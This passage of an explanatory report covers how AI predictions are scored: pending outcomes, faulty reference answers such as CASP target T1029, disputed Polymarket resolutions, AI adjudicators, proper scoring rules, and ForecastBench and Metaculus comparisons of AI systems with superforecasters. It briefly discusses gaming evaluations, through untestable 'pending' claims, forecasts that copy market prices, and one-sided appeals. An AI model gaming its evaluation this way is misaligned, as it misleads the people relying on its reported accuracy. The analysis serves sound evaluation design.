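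Nobody had an answer key, so the team built automatic "validators" to weed out bad answers before any expert read them. In the standard version, a language model first works out what question an answer would fit and compares that with the real question. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each check runs three times, and the answer must pass every time.

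Nie and colleagues tested the validators on 500 answers to very hard exam questions whose correct answers they knew. The most precise version, which required both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to approve an answer, had a precision of 40% and a recall of about 25%. That works out to 40 approved answers, of which 16 were correct, and 49 correct answers rejected. With o3 alone, precision was 31% and recall 34%.

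Passing is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, and a rejected answer may still be correct. If the validators miss two-thirds of the correct answers on UQ as well, the rejected answers could include twice as many correct ones as the answers that passed. Rejected answers should also count as pending, although few experts are likely to read them. The validators were also unsuitable for ranking models, because four different models came first depending on which validator was used.

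Of the 500 unsolved questions, 144 had at least one answer that passed the validators. By September 2025, experts or the people who originally asked had checked 91 of these and accepted answers to only 10, six of them in mathematics. A common fault in the rejected answers was citing references that do not exist, which the validators had failed to detect.

Ten out of 91 is 11%, but this probably understates the share of passing answers that were correct. Nie and colleagues note that it is easier to prove an answer wrong than right, so the checked answers lean toward wrong ones. This is the opposite of the bias in protein databases. If we count answers instead of questions, 193 answers from the various models passed, and people checked 106 of them and accepted 11. The correct share is therefore between 6%, if all 87 unchecked answers are wrong, and 51%, if they are all right.

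The project seems to have stalled since then. Its leaderboard, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, still lists 10 solved questions, and its latest news item is from August 2025. Its nine models all date from 2025, so it doesn't measure how well current models would do.

GPT-5's place on the leaderboard shows how easily readers can mistake a pending answer for a wrong one. GPT-5 has 88 answers that passed the validators, more than any other model, but it scores 0 out of 500 and ranks sixth. DeepSeek R1, with 11 passing answers and one accepted by a person, ranks above it. Reviewers may have rejected all 88 of GPT-5's answers, or nobody may have read them. Readers can't tell which because the leaderboard doesn't give the number checked. Adding that number would fix the problem with almost no extra work.

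Finding willing reviewers is harder. In a contest for AI systems on formulas for mathematical constants, Ramanujan Machine (2026) accepted answers only from July 1 to August 1 and encouraged entrants to include code that others could rerun or a proof that a computer could check, partly to avoid being overwhelmed by verification. This should leave fewer answers pending, but it wouldn't help with UQ's questions about history or science fiction.

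### When "pending" becomes an excuse

If no prediction counts as wrong until someone refutes it, a developer could exploit that rule by filling a registry with claims that nobody is likely to test and saying for decades that the evidence is still coming.

Whether a long silence counts against a prediction depends on how hard anyone has looked. Let *p* be the chance that a prediction is right, judged before the wait, and *d* the chance that a right prediction would have been confirmed by now. If wrong predictions are never confirmed, the chance that a still-unconfirmed one is right is

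*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose a prediction starts with a 50% chance of being right and has not yet been confirmed. If only 4% of right predictions would have been confirmed by now, roughly the share of proteins that gained a finding in CAFA's second round, the chance falls to 49%, so the lack of confirmation is almost no evidence against the prediction. If a thorough search would have confirmed 90% of right predictions, the chance falls to 9%, and calling the entry "pending" is close to making excuses for it.

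Thorough searches happen, but someone has to pay for them. In CAFA's third round, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction*, went beyond waiting for the databases to grow and screened mutants across the whole genomes of a yeast and a bacterium. They were looking for genes involved in movement or in forming biofilms, the layers in which microbes stick to surfaces. Because such a screen covers the whole genome, the lack of an effect for a gene is evidence against a prediction that it is involved. A registry with a limited budget could commission such tests for its most important pending entries.

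The usual remedy is to give each entry an expiry date when it is logged, after which it no longer counts as pending. Deciding how to mark the entry then is difficult because it depends on what the model predicted. If the model predicted that a laboratory would confirm a protein's function by 2030, and none has, the prediction is wrong. If it predicted only that the protein has the function, marking the entry wrong in 2030 repeats the open-world mistake of treating an unconfirmed claim as false.

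Marking an expired entry void is fairer to the model but creates a loophole. If all 60 pending entries in the earlier example expired and the registry voided them and dropped them from its totals, the record would show 30 successes out of 40, and readers couldn't tell that most of the predictions were never resolved. The registry should therefore keep expired entries in the total when it calculates the bounds, which would still run from 30% to 90%. It should also set the expiry dates itself, based on how long a correct prediction of that kind normally takes to confirm, and not extend them.

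Publishing both bounds removes most of the incentive to make vague predictions. If the developer in the example adds 100 claims that nobody can test, the upper bound rises from 90% to 95%, but the lower bound falls from 30% to 15%. The lower bound is the better guide for anyone deciding whether to rely on the system, because it counts as correct only the predictions that outcomes have confirmed.

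The lower bound penalizes systems whose predictions are slow or expensive to check, which may include some of the most useful ones. A medical model's warnings may stay pending indefinitely for patients who never have a biopsy. Comparing systems on entries of the same kind and age is fairer. A 60% pending share means little a month after the predictions, but it is a bad sign after ten years if most correct predictions of that kind are confirmed within two.

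## When the recorded outcome is itself wrong or disputed

A recorded outcome can be wrong because the measurement was faulty, or because an adjudicator misread the rule or missed the evidence. A good prediction may then be recorded as a failure, as happened with one protein in CASP's 2020 round.

### T1029, where the laboratory was wrong

*The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR* (Fowler and Williamson, 2022) reports that the best prediction for the protein T1029 scored only 45 out of 100 on GDT_TS, CASP's measure of closeness to the laboratory structure. AlphaFold2's median score in that round of CASP was 92. The laboratory had used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures proteins in solution, while AlphaFold2 had learned from crystal structures. So either the laboratory structure was poor or AlphaFold2 was bad at predicting shapes in solution.

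Researchers can distinguish these explanations using the raw data, but not using GDT_TS. An NMR experiment produces a list of peaks, each a sign that two hydrogen atoms are close together, usually within about 5 ångströms. Many peaks could come from any of several pairs, so researchers have to work out which pair produced each one before computing a structure.

Huang and colleagues skipped that step and scored every structure directly against the peak list. Their measure, the DP score, rises when a structure accounts for the observed peaks and falls when it contains short distances that have no matching peak. A randomly coiling chain scores 0, and accurate structures usually score above 0.6. The laboratory's own models scored between 0.19 and 0.27. More than half of the CASP predictions scored higher, and the best reached 0.57.

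Fowler and Williamson reached the same conclusion with a program called ANSURR (Accuracy of NMR Structures Using RCI and Rigidity). It uses a different type of NMR data, the chemical shifts of atoms along the protein's backbone, to estimate how flexible each part of the chain is. It then compares this estimate with how flexible each part should be if a proposed structure is right. On this test, 51% of the predictions scored better than the laboratory's best model. Both tests rely on NMR measurements of the same protein, so they are not fully independent, but a mistake in the peak list would not affect ANSURR.

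The laboratory had used only peaks it could assign with little ambiguity, and many real peaks were missing from the list. The standard validation report had flagged no serious problem.

### Correcting the answer with the prediction's help

Two of the scientists who had solved the structure then redid the analysis with two of the researchers who had scored the predictions. They went through the spectra again and discarded oddly shaped peaks that neither the old structure nor AlphaFold2's model could explain. They started the peak-assignment program from AlphaFold2's models and dropped the constraints on five parts of the chain where those models strongly violated them. Finally, they computed a new structure from stretched-out chains, using the distances obtained this way. Measured against the new structure, AlphaFold2's GDT_TS rose from about 47 to 90. (The 47 is slightly above the 45 given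 earlier because Huang and colleagues scored only the well-defined parts of the chain.)

The score of 90 is weak evidence for AlphaFold2 by itself, because AlphaFold2's models had influenced which peaks stayed on the list and how the program interpreted them. Starting the last calculation from stretched-out chains removed only some of that influence. If AlphaFold2 had made a mistake that the data did not contradict, the correction could have copied it into the reference, and AlphaFold2 would then have been graded partly against its own prediction. Huang and colleagues warn about this risk and point out that the original analysis had also used a computed model, from the program CS-Rosetta, to help assign the peaks.

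The evidence that AlphaFold2 could not have influenced is stronger. The original peak list already fitted most of the predictions better than it fitted the laboratory structure, and ANSURR gave the same result. The laboratory had also measured the orientation of certain bonds and computed its structure to fit those measurements. AlphaFold2 never used them, yet its models fitted them better than the laboratory structure did for the one type of bond on which the models could be tested (an error score of 0.013, against 0.021).

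The procedure also does not simply return the prediction it starts from. When Huang and colleagues tried it on the membrane protein MipA, it did not reproduce AlphaFold2's complete barrel shape, because the data lacked the peaks needed to form two of the strands.

Another target, T1027, shows why a low score should not be blamed on the laboratory without checking. AlphaFold2's models of this protein, a light-producing enzyme from a marine organism, scored at most 67. The laboratory's models fitted the peaks better, with DP scores of 0.64 to 0.68 against 0.58 for the best prediction, and they also did better on ANSURR. AlphaFold2 had packed a helix from the wrong end of the chain into the protein's core. But a few peaks fit only AlphaFold2's arrangement, so a small share of the molecules may adopt it. The protein moves a lot, and no single shape describes it fully.

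Faulty references may be fairly common among NMR structures. Fowler and Williamson used ANSURR to compare AlphaFold's structures with laboratory NMR structures for 904 human proteins. AlphaFold's structure was much more accurate in 30% of cases, and the laboratory's in 2%. However, laboratories publish a set of models for each protein, and AlphaFold's average lead almost disappeared when Fowler and Williamson compared it with the best model in each set. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* (Tejero, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found that AlphaFold's models of six small proteins fitted the NMR data about as well as the laboratory structures, or better. This suggests that AlphaFold can handle proteins in solution, although crystal structures of the six may have been in its training data.

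### Rules that fail to settle the question

Sometimes everyone agrees on the facts, but the resolution rule doesn't settle the outcome. In 2025, people traded more than $200 million on Polymarket over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30. During that period, he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes how some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked traditional elements such as a tie or a matching set.

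Polymarket settles its questions through UMA, a blockchain service. Anyone can propose an answer by putting down a deposit, and the answer stands unless somebody challenges it in time. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gives the challenge period as two hours to two days and says people dispute only about 1.5% of proposals. Disputes can go to a vote among holders of UMA's digital token. In this case, people proposed and challenged both answers, and the token holders voted "no". Angry traders called the process centralized and subjective. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated it.

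Everyone could see the clothes, so more evidence would not have helped. The rule needed a definition of a suit, or a named person to decide borderline cases. The vote is also an odd way to find the truth. UMA fines token holders who vote incorrectly, but the majority decides which answer is correct, so voters have a reason to guess how others will vote.

Catching bad questions before anyone bets on them would be better, but it seems to be hard. Wen and colleagues showed four language models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes, and asked them to predict which ones would. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from events in the world rather than from the wording. The evidence doesn't fully support this, since the models may have missed ambiguities in the rules, and the suit dispute was entirely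 about a word.

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, offer a more detailed account of what goes wrong. Their benchmark asks language models to write short-term questions whose answers would help to forecast a bigger event. An AI adjudicator could not settle about 8% of these questions. Dai and colleagues examined 50 of the failures and sorted them into three types:

- **Data availability (50%).** The necessary figures were inaccessible, or nobody published them in enough detail. One question depended on a company's daily revenue, which appeared on a live dashboard that news sources did not archive.
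- **Observability (32%).** Nobody would reliably report the event, or its absence. For example, one question asked whether at least two women would appear on *TIME* covers in a given period. Two covers are enough for a "yes", but a "no" requires checking every cover.
- **Temporal misalignment (18%).** The event or the data came too late, as when a government report is delayed past the deadline.

The share of data failures is probably higher here than elsewhere because the adjudicator relied on news articles. A registry can prevent many of these failures by naming a backup source and allowing time for late data. For a claim like the one about *TIME*, the rule should name a complete list to check, such as the magazine's archive of covers.

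CruxBench gives an unresolvable question a score of zero instead of dropping it, so a model gains nothing by being vague.

### How often AI adjudicators get it wrong

People running a registry with thousands of entries will be tempted to let an AI system apply the rules. In a test reported in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert took an average of 13 minutes to check each question by hand. At that rate, checking the full set of 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours.

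The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was 89.3% accurate on Polymarket questions, compared with 98.2% for the answers people gave to UMA. Newer systems have done better in some tests.

| AI adjudicator | Questions checked | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*) | 1,660 from Polymarket | 89% |
| Vote of three models (Kota) | 1,189 from the betting exchange Kalshi | 83% |
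| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Dai and colleagues) | About 160 written by AI | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 breaking ties (Bosse and colleagues) | 100 written by AI | 96% |

These figures can't be used to rank the adjudicators, because the questions differed. Bosse and colleagues had already filtered out questions that looked hard to resolve, and Kota used small or older models that saw at most ten search results per question.

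A common mistake, as with the protein databases, is to treat missing evidence as a "no", which favors forecasters who habitually predict "no". Kota's three models had to decide whether the S&P 500 stock index had risen above 6,699.99 during a period in 2025. Their ten sources were all forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models answered "no", although the index had passed that level. Bosse and colleagues saw Gemini agents make the same mistake on a question about whether the US sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list.

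AI adjudicators also seem to void too few questions. The expert found that three of the 100 hand-checked questions should have been voided, and the AI system had voided one of them. It voided five of all 1,499 questions, while the expert's sample suggests the right number was closer to 60. None of the five came from Gemini.

Adding more models helps less when they tend to make the same errors. A majority vote among Kota's models was right 83% of the time, but it would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases. An adjudicator may therefore make the same errors as the system it is grading, especially if the same company built both.

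Kota also reports that letting the models debate lowered accuracy to 76%, and attributes the drop to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers. The thesis's own counts do not support this explanation. Only 88 individual answers changed during the debates, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, so something other than persuasion must explain most of the drop.

All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. A registry could therefore accept the confident, unanimous verdicts and send the rest to people, though it would still need to check some of the unanimous ones.

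Even a 5% error rate matters when the systems being graded are good. If verdict errors are unrelated to the forecaster's errors, a forecaster who is right with probability *a* will appear to be right with probability

0.95*a* + 0.05(1 − *a*).

If 5% of yes-or-no outcomes were recorded wrongly, independently of the forecaster's own errors, a perfect forecaster would appear to be right 95% of the time, and one who was actually right 95% of the time would appear to be right 90.5% of the time.

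### Appeals and open re-scoring

The scientists could correct T1029 because they still had the spectra. A registry of forecasts should likewise save a dated copy of whatever its adjudicator relied on, since web pages change. One question from Bosse and colleagues was whether a US government page would list certain road-safety grants during a set period. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes found archived copies of the page from that period. Gemini 3 Pro found an update date within the period on the current page and based its answer on that.

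Anyone should be able to appeal a verdict, including the system's developer. But developers will mostly appeal their losses, which biases the record even if every appeal is honest. Suppose a system guesses at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 5% of the verdicts are wrong. The registry will record about 500 successes and 500 failures. If the developer appeals all 500 failures and a careful judge corrects the 25 mistaken ones, the system's score rises to 52.5%, because the 25 wrong answers marked as right still count as successes. The remedy is to re-examine a random sample of all entries, including successes. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they checked all three of the round's NMR structures, including one that AlphaFold2 had predicted well.

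The system being graded may point out a possible error, but it should never be the only source of the correction. The research group Epoch AI followed a version of this rule with FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would review them before any new scores came out. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the new version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, and the old version is still available for comparison.

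Re-scoring should also cover every system that the error affected. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January, Epoch found a faulty grader for one problem and a faulty statement of another. It could re-grade the stored answers to the first problem. For the second, it re-ran only the models that had scored above 10%, which saved money but gave weaker models no chance to gain a point.

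A verdict can follow the resolution rule and still need correcting later. Suppose that in 2029 the asthma drug's sponsor discovers that a clinic had mixed up the drug and the placebo, and the corrected analysis shows no significant benefit. Juniper 2.1's rule relied on the first public report, so its entry properly resolved as "yes", even though the trial did not show that the drug works. A betting market has to treat a verdict as final at some point because it has already paid the winners, but a registry can publish the corrected verdict beside the original, with the reason. Juniper 2.1's Brier score would go from 0.18 to 0.98, and that of Juniper 3.0, which had given the drug a 55% chance, from about 0.41 to 0.61, so the newer version would now score better than the older one instead of worse.

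## Scoring resolved forecasts: tournaments between AI systems and people

One drug trial can't show which version of Juniper is the better forecaster, since either version could have been lucky. Forecasting tournaments reduce the role of luck by asking each entrant many questions. Some tournaments now compare AI systems with skilled people, and in 2026 the organizers of two of them could no longer tell whether the AI systems or the people were better. The significance of that result depends on how the scores work and how many questions they cover.

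### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Let *f* be the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better. *Foresight Arena* uses the 0-to-1 version, which gives the same forecasts half the score they would get on the scale used for Juniper. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

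Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *f*. On average, it should expect a score of

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so the forecaster's report can't change it. The term (*f* − *p*)² is zero when *f* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

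Some reasonable-looking scores do not reward honest forecasts. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) gives the example of a penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *f*, the expected penalty is *p* + *f*(1 − 2*p*). This is a straight line in *f*, so the best report is always 0% or 100% unless *p* is exactly one half. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalties are 0.21 and 0.30. A registry that graded by distance would therefore reward developers for making their models overconfident.

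The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln *f* if the event happens, ln(1 − *f*) if it doesn't.

A perfect logarithmic score is zero, and every other score is negative. If an event has probability *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*). Its slope with respect to *f*, *p*/*f* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), is zero only at *f* = *p*, where the expected score is highest.

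The Brier and logarithmic rules differ mostly in how they treat near-certainty. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecaster who had said 0% would score minus infinity. This heavy penalty seems right for a system that people might trust when it rules out a disaster, but one such mistake can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores and rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within a question's permitted range, so bots also avoid the penalty for their very worst answers.

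Kučinskas and his co-authors work on ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute. They proposed the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), to give readers a number that is easier to understand. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. They first wrote that the index was also strictly proper, but retracted the claim on March 5, 2026, after a reader pointed out that for a single question the index reduces to the plain-distance rule. The institute noted that the error did not affect ForecastBench's rankings, since the index puts entrants in the same order as the average Brier score. The error would matter if someone paid forecasters according to their index score on each question.

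### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events it calls 70% likely occur. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowds' forecasts generally matched the observed rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, so forecasts can be well calibrated overall and still be poorly calibrated on important questions.

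A calibrated forecaster can also be useless. In one of Metaculus's 2026 tournaments, about a third of the yes-or-no questions resolved "yes". A bot that answered 33% every time would have been well calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.22. A bot that gave some of the same questions 90% and the rest 5%, and was calibrated on both groups, would have had a better score of about 0.06. Tournaments rank by proper scores because these account for both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

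Checking calibration also takes many entries. If a perfectly calibrated system makes 100 forecasts of 70%, anywhere from 61 to 79 of the events could easily happen.

### Comparing forecasters on the same questions, and on different ones

When two forecasters answer the same question, a simple comparison of log scores will do. Metaculus uses a head-to-head score, which for a question that resolves "yes" is

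100 × ln(*f*₁ / *f*₂).

If one forecaster said 80% and the other 70%, the first gains 13 points if the event happens and loses 41 if it doesn't. A peer score averages these comparisons over all the other entrants, so the scores on each question add up to zero and forecasters aren't penalized for answering hard questions. But a peer score also depends on how skilled the other entrants are, so a score of 15 against weak bots is much less impressive than 15 against professionals.

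Peer scores are less useful for a registry that wants to compare a 2026 model with a 2024 one, since they probably forecast different events. ForecastBench uses a difficulty adjustment instead. For some of its questions it fits a model in which each score is the sum of two numbers, one for the forecaster and one for the question:

score = forecaster's weakness + question's difficulty.

Suppose system A averaged 0.10 on questions from 2024 and system B averaged 0.08 on questions from 2026, where lower scores are better. A third system, C, answered both sets and scored 0.14 on the first and 0.09 on the second, so the 2024 questions were apparently harder by 0.05. A beat C by 0.04 and B beat C by only 0.01, so A is the better forecaster by 0.03, despite its worse average.

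This assumes that C was equally good both times. A language model's information about current events gets more out of date as its training data ages. If C had got worse by 2026, the newer questions would look harder than they were, and B would get too much credit. ForecastBench limits this problem by excluding models from its difficulty estimates more than a year after their training data ends.

### How ForecastBench works

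An easier way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have already happened but that its training data shouldn't cover. Several early claims that AI had matched human forecasters came from such tests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of these claims, did not treat them as conclusive. In one test of 177 past questions, a model's Brier score of 0.0934 beat a human crowd's 0.0952, but only after a statistical correction not applied to the crowd. Without the correction, the model scored 0.0999. Misdated search results may also have exposed the model to information from after the events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers prospective questions the ideal test.

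The ForecastBench contest uses only questions whose answers are not yet known. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) describe the original design in *ForecastBench*. The contest now releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from public data series. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. These questions need almost no adjudication, because a program looks up the answers in the database. The other half are "market questions", taken from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar platforms. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

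The original design asked for forecasts of each dataset question at eight horizons, from a week to ten years, so some entries will be pending well into the 2030s. It also gave unresolved market questions a provisional score based on the forecast's distance from the crowd's latest forecast. Karger and colleagues defend this by arguing that crowds tend to approach the truth as the deadline nears. But like counting disagreement with experts as error, the provisional score penalizes a forecaster who is right when the crowd is wrong.

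A new system has to wait 50 days to join the main ranking, because it takes about that long for enough questions to resolve, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Even then the order isn't very stable, since the institute's own tests found that only about 70% of the top quarter on market questions held their place after 50 days, according to *The Copier Line*, a later analysis by the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026). A preliminary board ranks a system sooner, once 225 of its dataset forecasts have resolved, which usually takes about ten days.

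### The July 2026 finding

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments. In its first round, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat every model, and the best models did about as well as the median answer from members of the public. By October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had a score of 0.101. Bastani and his co-authors extrapolated that models would catch up around November 2026.

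They were a few months too cautious. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy could not be distinguished from the superforecasters'. The best was from the company Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On the preliminary board, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

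Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds described Cassi's method in January in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches the web, and combines forecasts from several models. On market questions, it then compares its forecast with the market price. If the two are far apart, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This last step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the 0.017 gap between the best systems and the superforecasters at the time.

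The institute's test produces a p-value, the chance of a shortfall at least this large if the AI were as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and 0.14 for the Google DeepMind entry. An equally accurate system would do as badly as the DeepMind entry, or worse, about one time in seven, which is too often to rule out equal accuracy but is hardly evidence for it.

### A human baseline from 2024

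The institute's first caveat is that the superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts once, in July 2024. It adds that the statistical link between their questions and today's becomes less reliable with time. It also warns that results may change as more questions resolve, and that the data are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Dominus counts 39 superforecasters and finds that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Market questions make up half of the overall score, so half of the superforecasters' score depends on those 57. The newest systems answered none of them, so they can only be compared with the superforecasters indirectly on market questions.

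Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it cites a randomized trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results had made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which usually beats most of the individuals in the crowd. Both objections are valid, and nobody has measured which effect is bigger.

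The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. New forecasts would bring the baseline up to date, though Good Judgment expects the other problems to remain if the superforecasters work under the same conditions.

### How much comes from the market price

On the main ForecastBench board, entrants see the market's probability for each market question, as it stood about ten days before the deadline. They can do well by copying it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a percentage point on the rest. Its accuracy on these questions therefore reflects the accuracy of the markets much more than its own forecasting ability.

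Dominus rescored 527 entries to see which had improved on the market. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. The institute's own simple models scored about 52 on the Brier Index without the market price and about 68 with it. They would have scored about 71 by submitting the price unchanged.

This test was somewhat harder to pass than Dominus's headline suggests, because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due. That price was more accurate than the older one in the prompts (a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084). An entry could therefore fail the test and still have improved on the price in its prompt. However, a system with web access could have looked up the newer price.

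Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, came close to passing, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that these p-values don't need the correction because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis began. The argument works for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it ranked first, partly on the same forecasts.

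So Cassi's system probably adds information beyond the market price, as the superforecasters did. We know much less about how it would do on questions that have no market, such as the one about Juniper's asthma drug. Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions are as demanding as the institute believes. A good database helps a lot with two of the institute's own examples: whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

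Good Judgment's preferred evidence is a *Financial Times* comparison of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment says that an AI system that relied heavily on market prices did no better than the market, while superforecasters have consistently beaten it. But the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the sample is very small.

Dominus also found that a forecaster's published score can change without any new forecasts, a problem that any registry could have. For example, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the benchmark adds the average difficulty of all its questions before converting scores to the index, and the newer questions were harder. A reader who compared the superforecasters' April figure with Cassi's August figure of 76.6 would have wrongly thought that the superforecasters were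 well ahead. Dominus recommends quoting the difference from the market's score, which hardly changes.

### Metaculus's professionals against the bots

FutureEval, Metaculus's series of AI tournaments, avoids the problem of an old baseline by paying people to forecast in the same season as the bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a tournament that ran from January 7 to April 15, 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, after Metaculus annulled another 30. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. Bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

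Metaculus then compared the ten Pros with the ten best bots, combining each team's forecasts into one per question, usually by taking the median. It chose the bots by their results on the other questions, so that a bot couldn't make the team through luck on the 99 used for the comparison.

The scores below are the bot team's average head-to-head points per question. A negative score means the Pros did better. The interval is the range of true averages reasonably consistent with the data.

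| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (inferred) |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. At −1.25, the difference is about 1%. In July, before the spring results came out in September, Good Judgment wrote that the Pros had won every contest "by a large margin", which was true of most of the results published by then.

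Wilson (2026) reported the latest round in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on December 1. The Pros led by 0.26 points, which is closer to zero than the spring score but less certain. The p-value for that lead is 0.935. If it comes from an ordinary t-test, the confidence interval extends about six points either way. The p-value of 0.784 for the change since spring is consistent with that estimate. The Pros could therefore have been further ahead in summer than in spring.

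The spring contest was less close in the individual results than in the team scores. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot on the shared questions. In summer only four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

The result also depends on which bots are in the AI team and how many, so any claim that AI has matched people should specify both. In summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, but all 274 bots together scored −12.08. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

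### How many questions it would take

The spring interval runs 3.62 points either side of −1.25. Intervals of this kind shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so narrowing it to one point either way would take

99 × (3.62 / 1)² ≈ 1,300 questions.

At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, this would take more than four years. By then the bots would be several generations newer, and the average would describe systems that no one still used. The realistic alternative is to ask more questions at once, which is expensive because Pros have to answer all of them. If the summer round had about as many questions as the spring one, its noisier results imply that roughly three times as many questions would be needed.

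Even 1,300 is optimistic, since that figure is correct only if the questions are independent. Ten questions about one election may all depend on the same surprise. If questions come in groups of *m* and the scores within a group have correlation *r*, the required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 would raise 1,300 to about 2,900.

A registry could work with far fewer entries if it only needs to detect large differences. The 93 questions of Q2 2025 were more than enough to show that the bots were behind by about 20 points. Registries will need thousands of entries mainly when the systems they compare perform similarly, which is also when developers will most want to claim first place.

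### Why "not distinguishable" isn't "equal"

With few enough questions, any two forecasters are statistically indistinguishable. In Q4 2024 the bots scored −8.9 against the Pros, with a confidence interval that barely included zero, so the usual test found no significant difference between them. The bots lost heavily in the next two seasons. They were almost certainly already worse in Q4, but the test was too weak to show it.

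Someone who wants to claim equality should first say how big a gap would still count as equal, then check that the whole interval fits within that margin. The spring interval, −4.87 to 2.37, fits within a margin of five points but not three. The summer interval fits within neither. Metaculus warns readers not to mistake its spring result for a tie.

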